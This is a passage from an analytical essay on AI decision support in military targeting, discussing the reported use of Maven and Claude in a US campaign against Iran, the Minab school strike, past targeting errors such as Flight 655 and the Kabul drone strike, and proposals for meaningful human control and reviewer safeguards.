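Accounts of the first day differ over what the figure of 1,000 targets refers to. US Central Command said it had struck more than 1,000 targets. Just Security writes that the US reportedly selected that many, and The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly that many. These numbers can differ because an army can strike targets its staff chose years earlier, and software can suggest targets that nobody attacks. Only the number of strikes comes from the military.

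How demanding the review would have been depends on the time per target.

| Time per target | Hours of work for 1,000 targets | People needed for one eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |

At the pace the Israeli officer described, one person could review 1,000 targets in under six hours. Spending 30 minutes on each would take 63 people an eight-hour shift, which a large headquarters could provide. The IDF has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" finding sites and building target lists. By 11 March they had together hit about 8,900 targets. If "thousands" meant 5,000 hours and the lists covered all of these targets, each received about 34 minutes on average, including the time spent finding it.

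The table covers only one reviewer per target. In the US process, one of a small number of three-star commanders usually gives the approval. A commander who spent one minute on each of 1,000 targets would need nearly 17 hours, so for most targets the commander must rely on a summary and on checks made lower in the chain of command. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

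Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that people would always decide what to shoot and when, and that AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds. If the software saves time on searching and copying, reviewers can spend as long on each target as before. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described this kind of saving in a video, explaining that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

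The danger is that the army uses the saved time to attack more targets. Just Security reports that 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what the military could process before Maven. With the same number of reviewers, a target that used to get 30 minutes would get three. The US assigned more analysts to vetting as the war went on, so the reduction in review time may have been smaller.

Review time is particularly valuable when people are more accurate than the program. According to Pentagon data reported in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. If Maven's errors were unrelated to the analysts', the analyst would be right in more than three out of four disagreements. Newer versions may do better, but at those rates an analyst who looked carefully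 at the image would correct many of the program's mistakes.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent, while a Bloomberg report puts the number of children killed at 123.

The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images showed a wall between the building and the base from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. The New York Times (2026) also found that the watchtowers were gone and the walls had been painted blue and pink.

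US records were out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains a database of potential targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told the Times that when the agency's coding reached Central Command, it still labelled the school as a military target. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the analyst recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.

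Someone might still have caught the outdated record in time. CNN reported in July that the platform on which staff develop targets contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that the military ignored these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Harici, a Turkish news site, citing the same CNN report, says a senior officer had to approve a target before it could join a strike list. If the sources are right, somebody with the power to refuse the target had a readable reason to check the intelligence again.

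Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon investigation, which is based on what officials involved in the investigation said. They said the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and also mentioned cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. Both Indian newspapers draw on Bloomberg, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

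The Pentagon has been slow to give its own account of the strike. Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). More than 120 days after the strike, there was still no final accounting (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The New Indian Express writes that the full investigation remains unpublished, so the details above still come from what officials told reporters.

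Even the reason for the attack was unclear at first. In March, one person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Neither person was necessarily involved in approving the strike. If the people who approved it had disagreed in this way beforehand, at least one of them would have been wrong about the reason for it.

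### Whether AI contributed to the Minab strike

No public finding shows that software chose the school. The New Indian Express concludes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack it. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site was not already on a target list, because the US had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Palantir has said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and Hindustan Times reports no evidence that Palantir's software was at fault.

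The officials did describe a different role for AI, saying that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on it, especially on Maven, because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This looks like an omission error. The staff could have avoided it without understanding Maven's calculations if tests and clear instructions had made them aware that they could not rely on Maven for this check.

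It is unclear how this fits with CNN's report, since staff who saw warnings had no reason to wait for Maven to issue one. Different people may have used the two systems, or the warnings may not have been carried over into Maven with the target. In the second case, planners would not have known how old the evidence was. That would be a form of opacity, but showing the date of the evidence beside the target would have removed it without any explanation of the model.

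A readable formula would have failed in the same way. Given a record describing the site as a naval base, it would have scored the school highly as a target, and anyone who redid the calculation would have got the same score. Because the mistake was in the record, the Minab strike gives little support to the opacity premise.

Checking the database record would probably not have taken long either. Comparing it with a recent satellite image might take five minutes, so checking 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, or one shift for 11 people. The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, because military bases can have sports fields too and nobody knew in advance which target was a mistake. But the warnings about old intelligence would have narrowed the search.

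Software may still have contributed to the strike on the school by making so many strikes possible. If the older process could have prepared only 100 targets for the first day, and the school had been 700th on the list, it would not have been hit that day, and someone might have looked at it again before its turn came. People ordered the overwhelming assault, but that order was easier to give when software could help supply the targets. This would be a harm from AI even if every output was correct and fully explained.

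After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The reply to Maoz proposed a program of this kind. Such tools could help, but the reported warnings already served part of this purpose. A flag that a busy commander can dismiss without giving a reason may not help much more than those warnings did.

Lawyers' assessments also focus on verification. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) regards the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* interprets the preliminary findings as evidence of a direct attack on the school after an apparent failure to verify the target. A non-binding report by a UN-backed fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe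 that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. None of these conclusions depends on whether the software was opaque.

Investigators can separate the possible causes of a bad strike only if the army keeps the right records. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press. An army that cannot determine this also cannot say whether a reviewer had independent evidence or only the program's output.

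## Whether decisions made without the machine are better informed

Armies attacked the wrong people long before they used software to propose targets, so anyone who rejects an opaque system has to say what the reviewer would rely on instead. Usually that would be an informant's report, an analyst's judgement or a summary by another officer's staff. Defenders of the software argue that these sources are opaque too, and that critics therefore hold machines to a standard that no human targeting process meets.

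### Whether people are any less opaque

In a widely cited version of this reply, which concerns decisions such as bail and loans, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that regulators may be asking more of software than they ask of people. A judge can give reasons for refusing bail, but those reasons do not describe what happened in the judge's brain. Hunches and first impressions may have strongly influenced the decision without the judge noticing. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanations but object to demands for a system's inner workings, since people justify what they do in a few sentences about the factor that mattered most.

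Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

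For strike approval, Hill's first premise is plausible for level 4 information but much less so for level 3, because an analyst can point a colleague to the footage, while a bare score includes no such evidence. The reply therefore answers the demand that every reviewer be able to follow the calculation, but not the demand for evidence about the target. If the demand for evidence also applies to people, it rules out relying on an analyst who only says "trust me".

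A defender can also point out that the officer who approves a strike may never speak to the person who watched the footage. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) draws on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners and on her attendance at targeting courses and exercises. It describes a six-phase NATO process in which political leaders approve broad sets of targets before planning starts, and staff narrow the choice over several later phases. Intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90% of the work.

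Doubts can disappear along such a chain without any machine learning. Suppose an informant says that his cousin saw rockets in a workshop. His handler writes "source reports rockets", an analyst shortens this to "rockets at site", and the commander sees a slide labelled "weapons store". The commander has a label without the grounds for it, much like the officer with the score.

The difference is that the commander can trace this chain back by telephone until someone mentions the cousin. Ekelhof thinks software could increase people's control by giving them a better picture of the situation, or reduce it if armies do not think through how it changes the work. The outcome probably depends on whether the army keeps the intermediate reports accessible.

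### How people judge under threat

*The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who does not exist. In one of the critics' examples, a soldier meets boys playing with realistic toy guns while their mother looks on in fear. To spare them, he has to read her expression as fear rather than anger, see that the boys are playing, conclude that they are not taking part in the fighting, and lower his weapon. Heller asks what happens if this soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just watched a friend die. Even if he got each step right nine times out of ten, independently of the others, he would get all four right only about two times in three.

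Heller also cites experiments by Joshua Correll and colleagues in which participants briefly saw images of men holding guns or harmless objects and had to decide whether to shoot. They mistakenly shot Black men more often than white men. They needed less certainty before shooting when the man was Black, though they were no worse at telling a gun from a phone. This is as if Christo's army had used a threshold of six for one group and seven for another without anyone choosing to. In a similar test, American military cadets were more likely to mistake a tool for a gun after seeing the faces of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

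These experiments test decisions made in seconds, but a reviewer of a planned target may have days. More time should reduce such errors but does not remove all of them. People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. Heller's sources suggest that a lieutenant who has seen roadside bombs explode will expect more of them than one who has only read the reports, and that expectation could last through a long meeting.

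Heller predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. The ethicist French, in *War and Technology*, objects to a similar claim by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, because nobody can easily test a comparison between real soldiers and robots that do not exist yet. She also describes a case in which a person made a better decision than the available evidence supported. In Somalia in 1992, Colonel Michael Campbell had orders to destroy three enemy tanks. Their turrets turned towards his unit, and his subordinates urged him to fire. Something made him hesitate. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. The crews had abandoned the tanks overnight, and the children had been playing in them.

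Campbell may have acted only on instinct, so his judgement was as opaque as any neural network's. Critics of opaque software can admire it without applying a double standard, because he used it to hold fire. An unexplained hunch is a reason to wait and look again, but a poor reason to kill someone. For the same reason, a completely opaque program that warns "there may be children here" can still be useful, since a false alarm usually causes only a delay or a missed target.

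### What software might add

Supporters think software can inform a decision better than people can, because it can search more data than any staff could read, look for civilians near a target and detect when two records disagree. Much of the published advocacy is about weapons rather than decision support. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that well-designed autonomous weapons could improve the ethical use of force. CNA (2018), a research organisation that advises the US military, drew on recent American operations to argue that United Nations talks on such weapons should focus on outcomes rather than the process of human control.

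An invented example shows how the claim could be true of decision support. An army has 1,000 proposed targets, 20 of them mistakes, and its reviewers would find 10 of those on their own. A checking program flags 15 of the 20, along with 50 sound targets. Staff investigate all 65 closely and find the 15 mistakes. If they review the other targets as carefully as before, they will find two or three more.

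If the reviewers instead treat every target the program didn't flag as safe, they find only the 15 it flagged, which is still better than 10. But if the program flags only 8 of the 20 and the reviewers stop looking at the rest, they do worse than they would have without the program. The students in the flight simulator behaved somewhat like these reviewers when their aid failed to announce an event.

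The evidence that armies have achieved such gains is thin. Most of it consists of arguments from past errors, which show that people need help but not that software would have helped.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. The airliner was in the air for seven minutes, and the captain had less than five to decide what to do. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded it was descending at the speed of a fighter.

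Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reviewed the evidence in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He wrote that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had collected accurate data, but that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis had the altitude right, and people made the identification. Crowe's account makes it doubtful that the system recognised an airliner and the crew overruled it, as Kahn and colleagues claim.

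That identification came from an operator who picked up a signal of a kind that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The signal may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had to adjust the receiver's range by hand to follow a moving contact. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label. In the last half-minute before the captain's decision, a sailor reported that the aircraft's altitude was falling. Three others agreed, though perhaps not independently. Even with the sailor's testimony, the investigators could not explain his mistake, so in this case the human source was more opaque than the machine.

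Crowe recommended that the main display show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which would have given the captain correct information without any machine learning. But he doubted that the altitude report was decisive, since the aircraft could have attacked from its true height and was heading for the ship without answering warnings. He had some stake in this view, because soon after the attack he had announced that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal corridor, and the investigators contradicted him on all three points (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*).

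A modern program that scored the aircraft's threat level might not have saved it either. The flight was 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure, three or four miles off the centre of the corridor, and silent on the radio. Software trained to look for unusual behaviour could have rated it hostile for these reasons. A program that only compared the crew's reports with the radar data would have been much more useful.

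### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021 a US drone crew killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the city's airport, and the US expected another attack. Intelligence reports had mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. Drone operators followed one for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He loaded water containers, which the military mistook for explosives.

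As far as is publicly known, no AI system proposed this target. People had hours of video and could have checked it as often as they liked. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He also found that a child was visible in the footage about two minutes before the launch, although easy to miss. Soon after a bombing, a crew that expected another attacker could interpret almost anything Ahmadi did as preparation for an attack.

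Of these cases, this one most strongly supports using software that looks for civilians, because the evidence was already on the screen and there was a little time to act on it. If a program had flagged a small figure in the yard, no explanation of how it worked would have been needed. A search of records might also have connected the car with the aid organisation. But a program that scored vehicles by their movements could have made the same mistake as the people, since it would have had the same evidence of the car, its suspicious stops and the containers.

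Said recommended giving someone the job of challenging the strike team's assumptions. A person can do that without AI, and it addresses the problem more directly than adding another source of information that the team could interpret to fit its theory.

### Ramos's mistake in Afghanistan

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, twenty hours into a firefight. Ramos (2026) recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* that radio intercepts indicated the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

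Ramos had three sources that agreed, which is normally a very good reason to believe something, but how good depends on whether the sources were independent. Suppose the enemy was equally likely to be there or not, and each source would report movement 80% of the time if he was and 20% if he was not. One report then raises the probability that he was there to 80%, and three independent reports raise it to more than 98%. But if the snipers and gunners saw what the intercepts had led them to expect, the probability would be much closer to 80%. The same applies to the sailors on the *Vincennes* who agreed about the altitude.

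Ramos thinks an AI that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Since all the information he had was consistent, the AI would have needed something he lacked to find a contradiction, perhaps an accurate map of where other Rangers were. He still opposes letting a machine decide. A child crouching beside a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he doubts that a program comparing patterns of pixels can tell which.

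He concludes that software should inform the decision and a person should make it. That is a reasonable lesson from his case, but his argument about the child also applies to software that only gives advice. If a program cannot determine whether the child is planting a bomb, the label "planting a bomb" leaves a reviewer no better informed, and perhaps worse off.

### Questions, blame and repeated mistakes

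Critics have a good answer to the double-standard reply, which is that a commander can question an analyst before a strike and hold the analyst responsible afterwards. Questioning does matter, and an analyst can also volunteer a doubt nobody asked about, as did the officer who raised the possibility of a commercial aircraft. A program can report only the kinds of problem its output allows for.

When investigators try to explain a mistake, the advantage of deciding without the machine is smaller than it looks. Nobody could find out from the sailor on the *Vincennes* why he had misreported the altitude. If the army has kept the data and the version of the software it used, investigators can run a program again on the same inputs, remove one record and see whether the output changes.

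People are also blamed less often than the argument suggests. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. But the defense secretary withdrew an administrative censure over Flight 655, and the Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike. Heller concludes that software creates no special problem unless it widens the existing accountability gap. Marta Bo replies in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody should treat that gap as inevitable, and that AI adds layers in which responsibility can get lost. Both seem right about the facts, but they disagree about whether a bad practice is an acceptable baseline.

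A program can also repeat one mistake across thousands of cases. Suppose 1,000 civilians deliver goods to enemy bases, and 20 analysts review 50 of them each. Each analyst has a 5% chance of wrongly treating all such deliveries as evidence of membership. On average, one analyst makes this mistake and wrongly lists 50 civilians as members. If a single program with the same 5% chance replaces the analysts, the average is still 50, but there is a 5% chance that it lists all 1,000. Somebody might notice that the analysts treat similar people differently, but a single program would not produce that disagreement.

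In return, engineers who find the fault can correct it everywhere at once, which is much harder with twenty people. People can also share a blind spot, as Correll's participants did. French objects that an average hides who suffers from the errors. She imagines a medical triage system that makes fewer mistakes than human medics but consistently underestimates the survival chances of one race or gender, and argues that it would be wrong to use it.

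A lower error rate can also lead to more deaths if the army uses the time it saves to attack more targets. At a 10% error rate, 1,000 strikes hit 100 wrong targets. If software halves the rate and the army carries out 3,000 strikes, it hits 150 wrong targets. *Crimes of Dispassion* warns that making violence more systematic can produce more of it. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece on Ukraine, describes targets arriving faster than any operator could review them. A supporter could answer that extra strikes may end a war sooner, but would need evidence for that.

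### A comparison that would settle the matter

Both sides make claims about who makes fewer mistakes, so the useful evidence would be error rates for the same task done with and without the machine. Bo asks how anyone can compare machines with people when armies lack or withhold statistics on human targeting errors. She also points out that armies use the two together, so comparing software alone with people alone is the wrong test.

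An army could test whether the software helps by collecting cases with known answers, from exercises with role-players or from old operations that investigators have examined thoroughly. It would randomly assign the cases to reviewers with and without the software, and give both groups the same time and raw intelligence. A third group could use a readable formula, which would show how much of any difference came from opacity. The army would measure the rates of wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately for each kind of person or building, then multiply them by the number of strikes it expected to carry out.

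If reviewers wrongly approved attacks on 2% of civilians without the software and 1% with it, each group in the test would need to judge about 2,300 civilians to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. The test would be expensive, but its sample would be small compared with the number of targets in the Iran campaign.

No army appears to have published a comparison of strike approvals made with and without the machine. The Pentagon's accuracy figures measure how well Maven and human analysts each identify objects, not how well analysts perform with Maven's help. The published results of the Israeli experiment do not show how often soldiers were right. The Cipher Brief fairly calls the debate "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical". Single disasters cannot replace the missing comparison. For example, nobody appears to have published how many outdated records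 like the one for the school in Minab reviewers caught during the same campaign, with or without Maven's help.

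## Meaningful human control and ways to inform the reviewer

Many governments and campaigners want a guarantee of meaningful human control, which means that people have enough understanding of a use of force, time to consider it and influence over it to be responsible for it. The word "meaningful" matters because a person can approve a strike without any of these.

### Where the idea comes from

Richard Moyes coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 while working for Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. As Wood (2026) recounts in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Moyes wanted regulation to focus on control "over individual attacks", so a general order to a fleet of machines would not have been enough. The group said little at first about what such control involved. In 2016 Moyes and the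 political scientist Heather Roff named four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement with a chance to intervene; and accountability.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact definition of meaningful human control, building on a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza think people control their behaviour if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. In this sense, a driver who would brake for a child controls the car even when no child appears.

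Their definition of meaningful human control has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. These reasons include facts such as whether an object is a tank. Under the tracing condition, it must be possible to trace the system's actions to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

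Suppose Christo made his six calls to persuade a brother to leave the opposing force. That is a good reason not to treat the calls as evidence against him, but his score would still be seven, so the program alone does not track that reason. If the reviewer counts as part of the system, the system would respond to the reason through a reviewer who found out about the brother and rejected the name, but not through one who would have confirmed the score whatever the file contained.

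Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent. A developer may know exactly when the program goes wrong but think the officer who approves the strike is entirely responsible. The officer may accept that responsibility without having heard about the program's weaknesses. Neither satisfies the condition. But someone could satisfy it without level 4 information, because a person can know when a program tends to fail without being able to follow its calculations.

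### Approval without control

If meaningful human control requires only that a person approve each strike, every decision-support system meets the requirement. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) extend the concept to address this problem in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. They argue that people have three roles when an army uses weapons: catching the system's failures, answering for the result, and ensuring that a moral agent makes the decision. A reviewer who has no time to verify a target cannot catch failures, and the approval becomes what Amoroso and colleagues call a "procedural façade of control".

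Amoroso and colleagues adapt their requirement for decision support from the Red Cross's 2021 position on autonomous weapons. People must be able to assess whether the system's claims about what it has perceived are true, make a well-informed judgement about its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and filter what it provides. This comes close to requiring level 3 information, which a score and phone records may not provide, however much time the army allows for review. The requirement therefore seems to rule out relying on some systems, although Amoroso and colleagues write mostly about haste.

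An army can create its own time pressure, but in some situations time is short anyway. A nuclear missile, for example, usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Some people hope that software will detect launches faster and leave leaders more time to decide. Suppose it reports a launch seven minutes sooner than analysts would. A false alarm could start a nuclear war, so somebody has to check the report, and if that takes seven minutes, the leaders have gained no time. The check is necessary even if the software is highly accurate in tests, because one rare mistake could be enough to start a war.

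In Gaza, the army itself created the shortage, if the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine are right. One said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

Amoroso and colleagues think the hurry also makes people rely on mental shortcuts, such as treating the information in front of them as all there is. A list of the men the program flagged gives no innocent explanation for a man's calls, so a reviewer has to make an effort to think of one. They recommend software that slows people down at the most serious decisions, a clear division of duties, and training that teaches doubt as well as procedure.

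### Wood's objections

Wood agrees that people must control their weapons, but he thinks some campaigners define control so strictly that it is in effect a ban. If a person had to control every individual attack, armies could not use some automatic missile defences that few people object to. Weapons that scatter smaller munitions over an area might also be ruled out, since nobody chooses where each munition lands.

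Wood illustrates his objection to the tracking condition with the thermostat in his office, which he sets to 72°F. A colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition and may fall ill if the room is too cold, which is a moral reason to raise the temperature. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, but Wood still controls it, and if the colleague falls ill, the fault is his for forgetting. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air also controls the gun, and uses that control criminally. International law does not require weapons to respond to reasons.

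Wood argues that control comes from the limits people set in advance. His example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can use it at night, away from building sites and farms, and for a limited time. The commander then decides what the weapon can hit without anyone approving the individual attacks.

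Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" if it carries out what a person has decided. He calls a system "will-offloading" if people let it decide for them, and his main example is decision support. The machine's recommendation comes first and frames everything the person thinks afterwards, and a person who always defers to it controls nothing. On this view, an army may have more control over an autonomous anti-tank weapon than over a list of names that officers approve one by one.

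This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks human approval is enough, but it fits poorly with the gun example. If someone who fires a gun blindly has control but uses it badly, so does a reviewer who could have opened the file but didn't bother. It would be more accurate to say that a reviewer loses control when the army gives them no real chance to check.

The contrast also depends on the kind of target. A commander can understand the description "heavy, loud and shaped like a tank" and can find out where bulldozers, which might also fit it, are working. If an autonomous weapon instead attacked anyone with a score of seven, the commander would not know which facts about those people had led to the attack, so the weapon would be no more an extension of the commander's will than a list of the same people.

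### Who is to blame for an uninformed approval

Suppose the army learns after the strike that Christo was a civilian who delivered bread to the base. The analyst who confirmed his score had the power to reject it, which is a reason to hold the analyst responsible. But the analyst had three minutes and a misleading translation, so one might think they deserve little blame, and perhaps that nobody else in the chain deserves enough blame to match the harm.

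The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish also warns that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside, an operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts stressed their error.

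Amoroso and colleagues repeat the point that someone who overrides a program can expect personal blame if the override goes wrong, while someone who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the program. This effect and the scapegoating of reviewers could occur in the same army, although they seem to conflict. The reviewer may feel safer approving a strike beforehand, and the commander may find it convenient to blame the reviewer after a scandal. So far there is little sign of such scapegoating for mistaken strikes. The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike, so the more common problem may be that no one answers for the mistake.

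A fair judgement of the reviewer has to consider what they could have done. An analyst who had an hour and never opened the file is negligent. The Nuremberg ruling that a general cannot use his own failure to ask as a defence suggests that this analyst cannot plead ignorance either. Analysts are hardly to blame if they had only three minutes and told the commander that this was not enough. Many will fall in between, because they knew that the check was worthless and said nothing.

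The person who set the three-minute limit is also responsible, but that does not reduce the blame of an analyst who ignored an hour's worth of evidence. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the management professor Michael Santoro proposes that everyone who designs, buys, tests or deploys a system be judged by the distinctions military justice already makes between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. An engineer who followed sound procedures would then face different consequences from one who ignored a known fault.

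An army can always name someone as responsible for the use of force, so naming a person is no evidence that they had any control. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defense secretary, said, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." That can be true even if the human is a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target.

### Changing how the reviewer works

If part of the problem is that people accept what a machine tells them, the army could require reviewers to judge the evidence before they see the output. This answers the psychological part of the checking premise. Buçinca and colleagues had some success with such a rule in their meal experiment, and Wood's worry about the order of communication also supports it. Under this rule, Christo's analyst would have received the calls, posts and camera sightings without the score, and had to write down whether they showed that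 he was a fighter.

The analyst would still know that the software had selected the file, which is itself an output. The army could hide this by adding files the program had not flagged. In the screening example, adding 940 files to the 3,760 flagged ones would make one in five a comparison file. The method takes time, and it doesn't help when people cannot interpret the evidence.

Showing the source and age of each piece of evidence answers the part of the opacity premise that concerns level 3. The screen might say that software translated both posts, that all three sightings depend on the same facial recognition program, or that nobody has confirmed a building's military use for ten years. But the Minab strike suggests that warnings are not enough, since staff reportedly ignored them. A stricter design would block the use of an old record until someone entered a recent image. This would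 probably have stopped the strike if staff had no easy way around the block.

A cap on the number of targets per reviewer answers the checking premise when reviewers fail to check because they lack time. At 30 minutes a target, one person can review at most 16 in an eight-hour shift. The 3,760 names in the screening example would then take 235 shifts, or about 12 working days for 20 people. A cap helps when the army has created the hurry, but not when a missile is on its way. The cap also has to count each person and building separately, because a commander could otherwise approve 50 of them as a single decision. Superiors would also have to stop rewarding reviewers for the number of targets they approve.

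None of this shows whether the reviews work. An army could find out by planting known false targets among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security has long done something similar, using software to add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Planted cases also make errors less rare, which could help reviewers catch them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching pictures missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

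The army would have to plant known fighters as well, because a reviewer who rejected everybody would get a perfect score on the false targets. If a team keeps 90% of the planted fighters and 40% of the planted civilians, and does equally well on the list from the screening example, 1,620 fighters and 784 civilians remain. The share of correct names rises from 48% to 67%. A small test would not measure the rejection rate reliably. If reviewers reject 12 of 20 planted civilians, their true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If they reject 60 of 100, the range is 50% to 69%.

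This remedy directly tests the premise that reviewers check the program's output. Someone could attack a planted target, so the planted cases would have to use fictional people or old operations, and the software would have to remove them before any orders went out. The planted civilians would also have to resemble the ones the program mistakes for fighters. If they were all women and children, a reviewer who checked only that the target was an adult man would pass.

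Recording reasons bears on the grounds premise because the reviewer must state a fact about the target. An entry such as "scored seven" would not meet this requirement, and an auditor could check a better one against the video. The audits are essential because people sometimes remember things that were not there, and a language model could write a plausible reason for every name on the list. If the army required a written reason only when a reviewer overrides the software, approving would always be the easier choice.

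### Setting limits in advance

Santoro thinks it is a mistake to rely on last-minute approval at all. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and little else is known. Soldiers look at how a van moves, when it appears and whether it is near known threats. He argues that if these clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, a model can use them too, and that otherwise the soldier is acting on intuition under stress. When a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, he sees no reason to think a tired person would do better with only seconds to decide.

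He would therefore have people decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians. During operations, they would watch the system for signs of failure instead of questioning each output. He thus rejects the assumption behind the grounds premise, that someone must understand the case for attacking each target.

Santoro is right that setting the threshold is one of the most important decisions and that nobody can do it consistently in the field. Watching the whole system can also reveal what no single file shows. In the screening example, when bombing made ordinary families move house, the stricter list would have grown from 1,298 names to 2,180. Someone watching the total could have noticed the rise and stopped the program.

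His argument is much weaker for targets that an army has days to consider. He assumes that the person has no more information than the system, but a reviewer with time can order a new satellite image or call an informant. Monitoring overall patterns would not reveal one outdated record, as in Minab. The law still requires attackers to verify a target where feasible and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian, and somebody has to do this for each target. Limits and monitoring are a good addition to individual review, and perhaps a substitute for it only when decisions must be made within seconds.

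### Lucy in the chocolate factory

Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, doubt that people can keep up at all. They illustrate this with an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they fall behind and hide unwrapped chocolates in their mouths, clothes and hats. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

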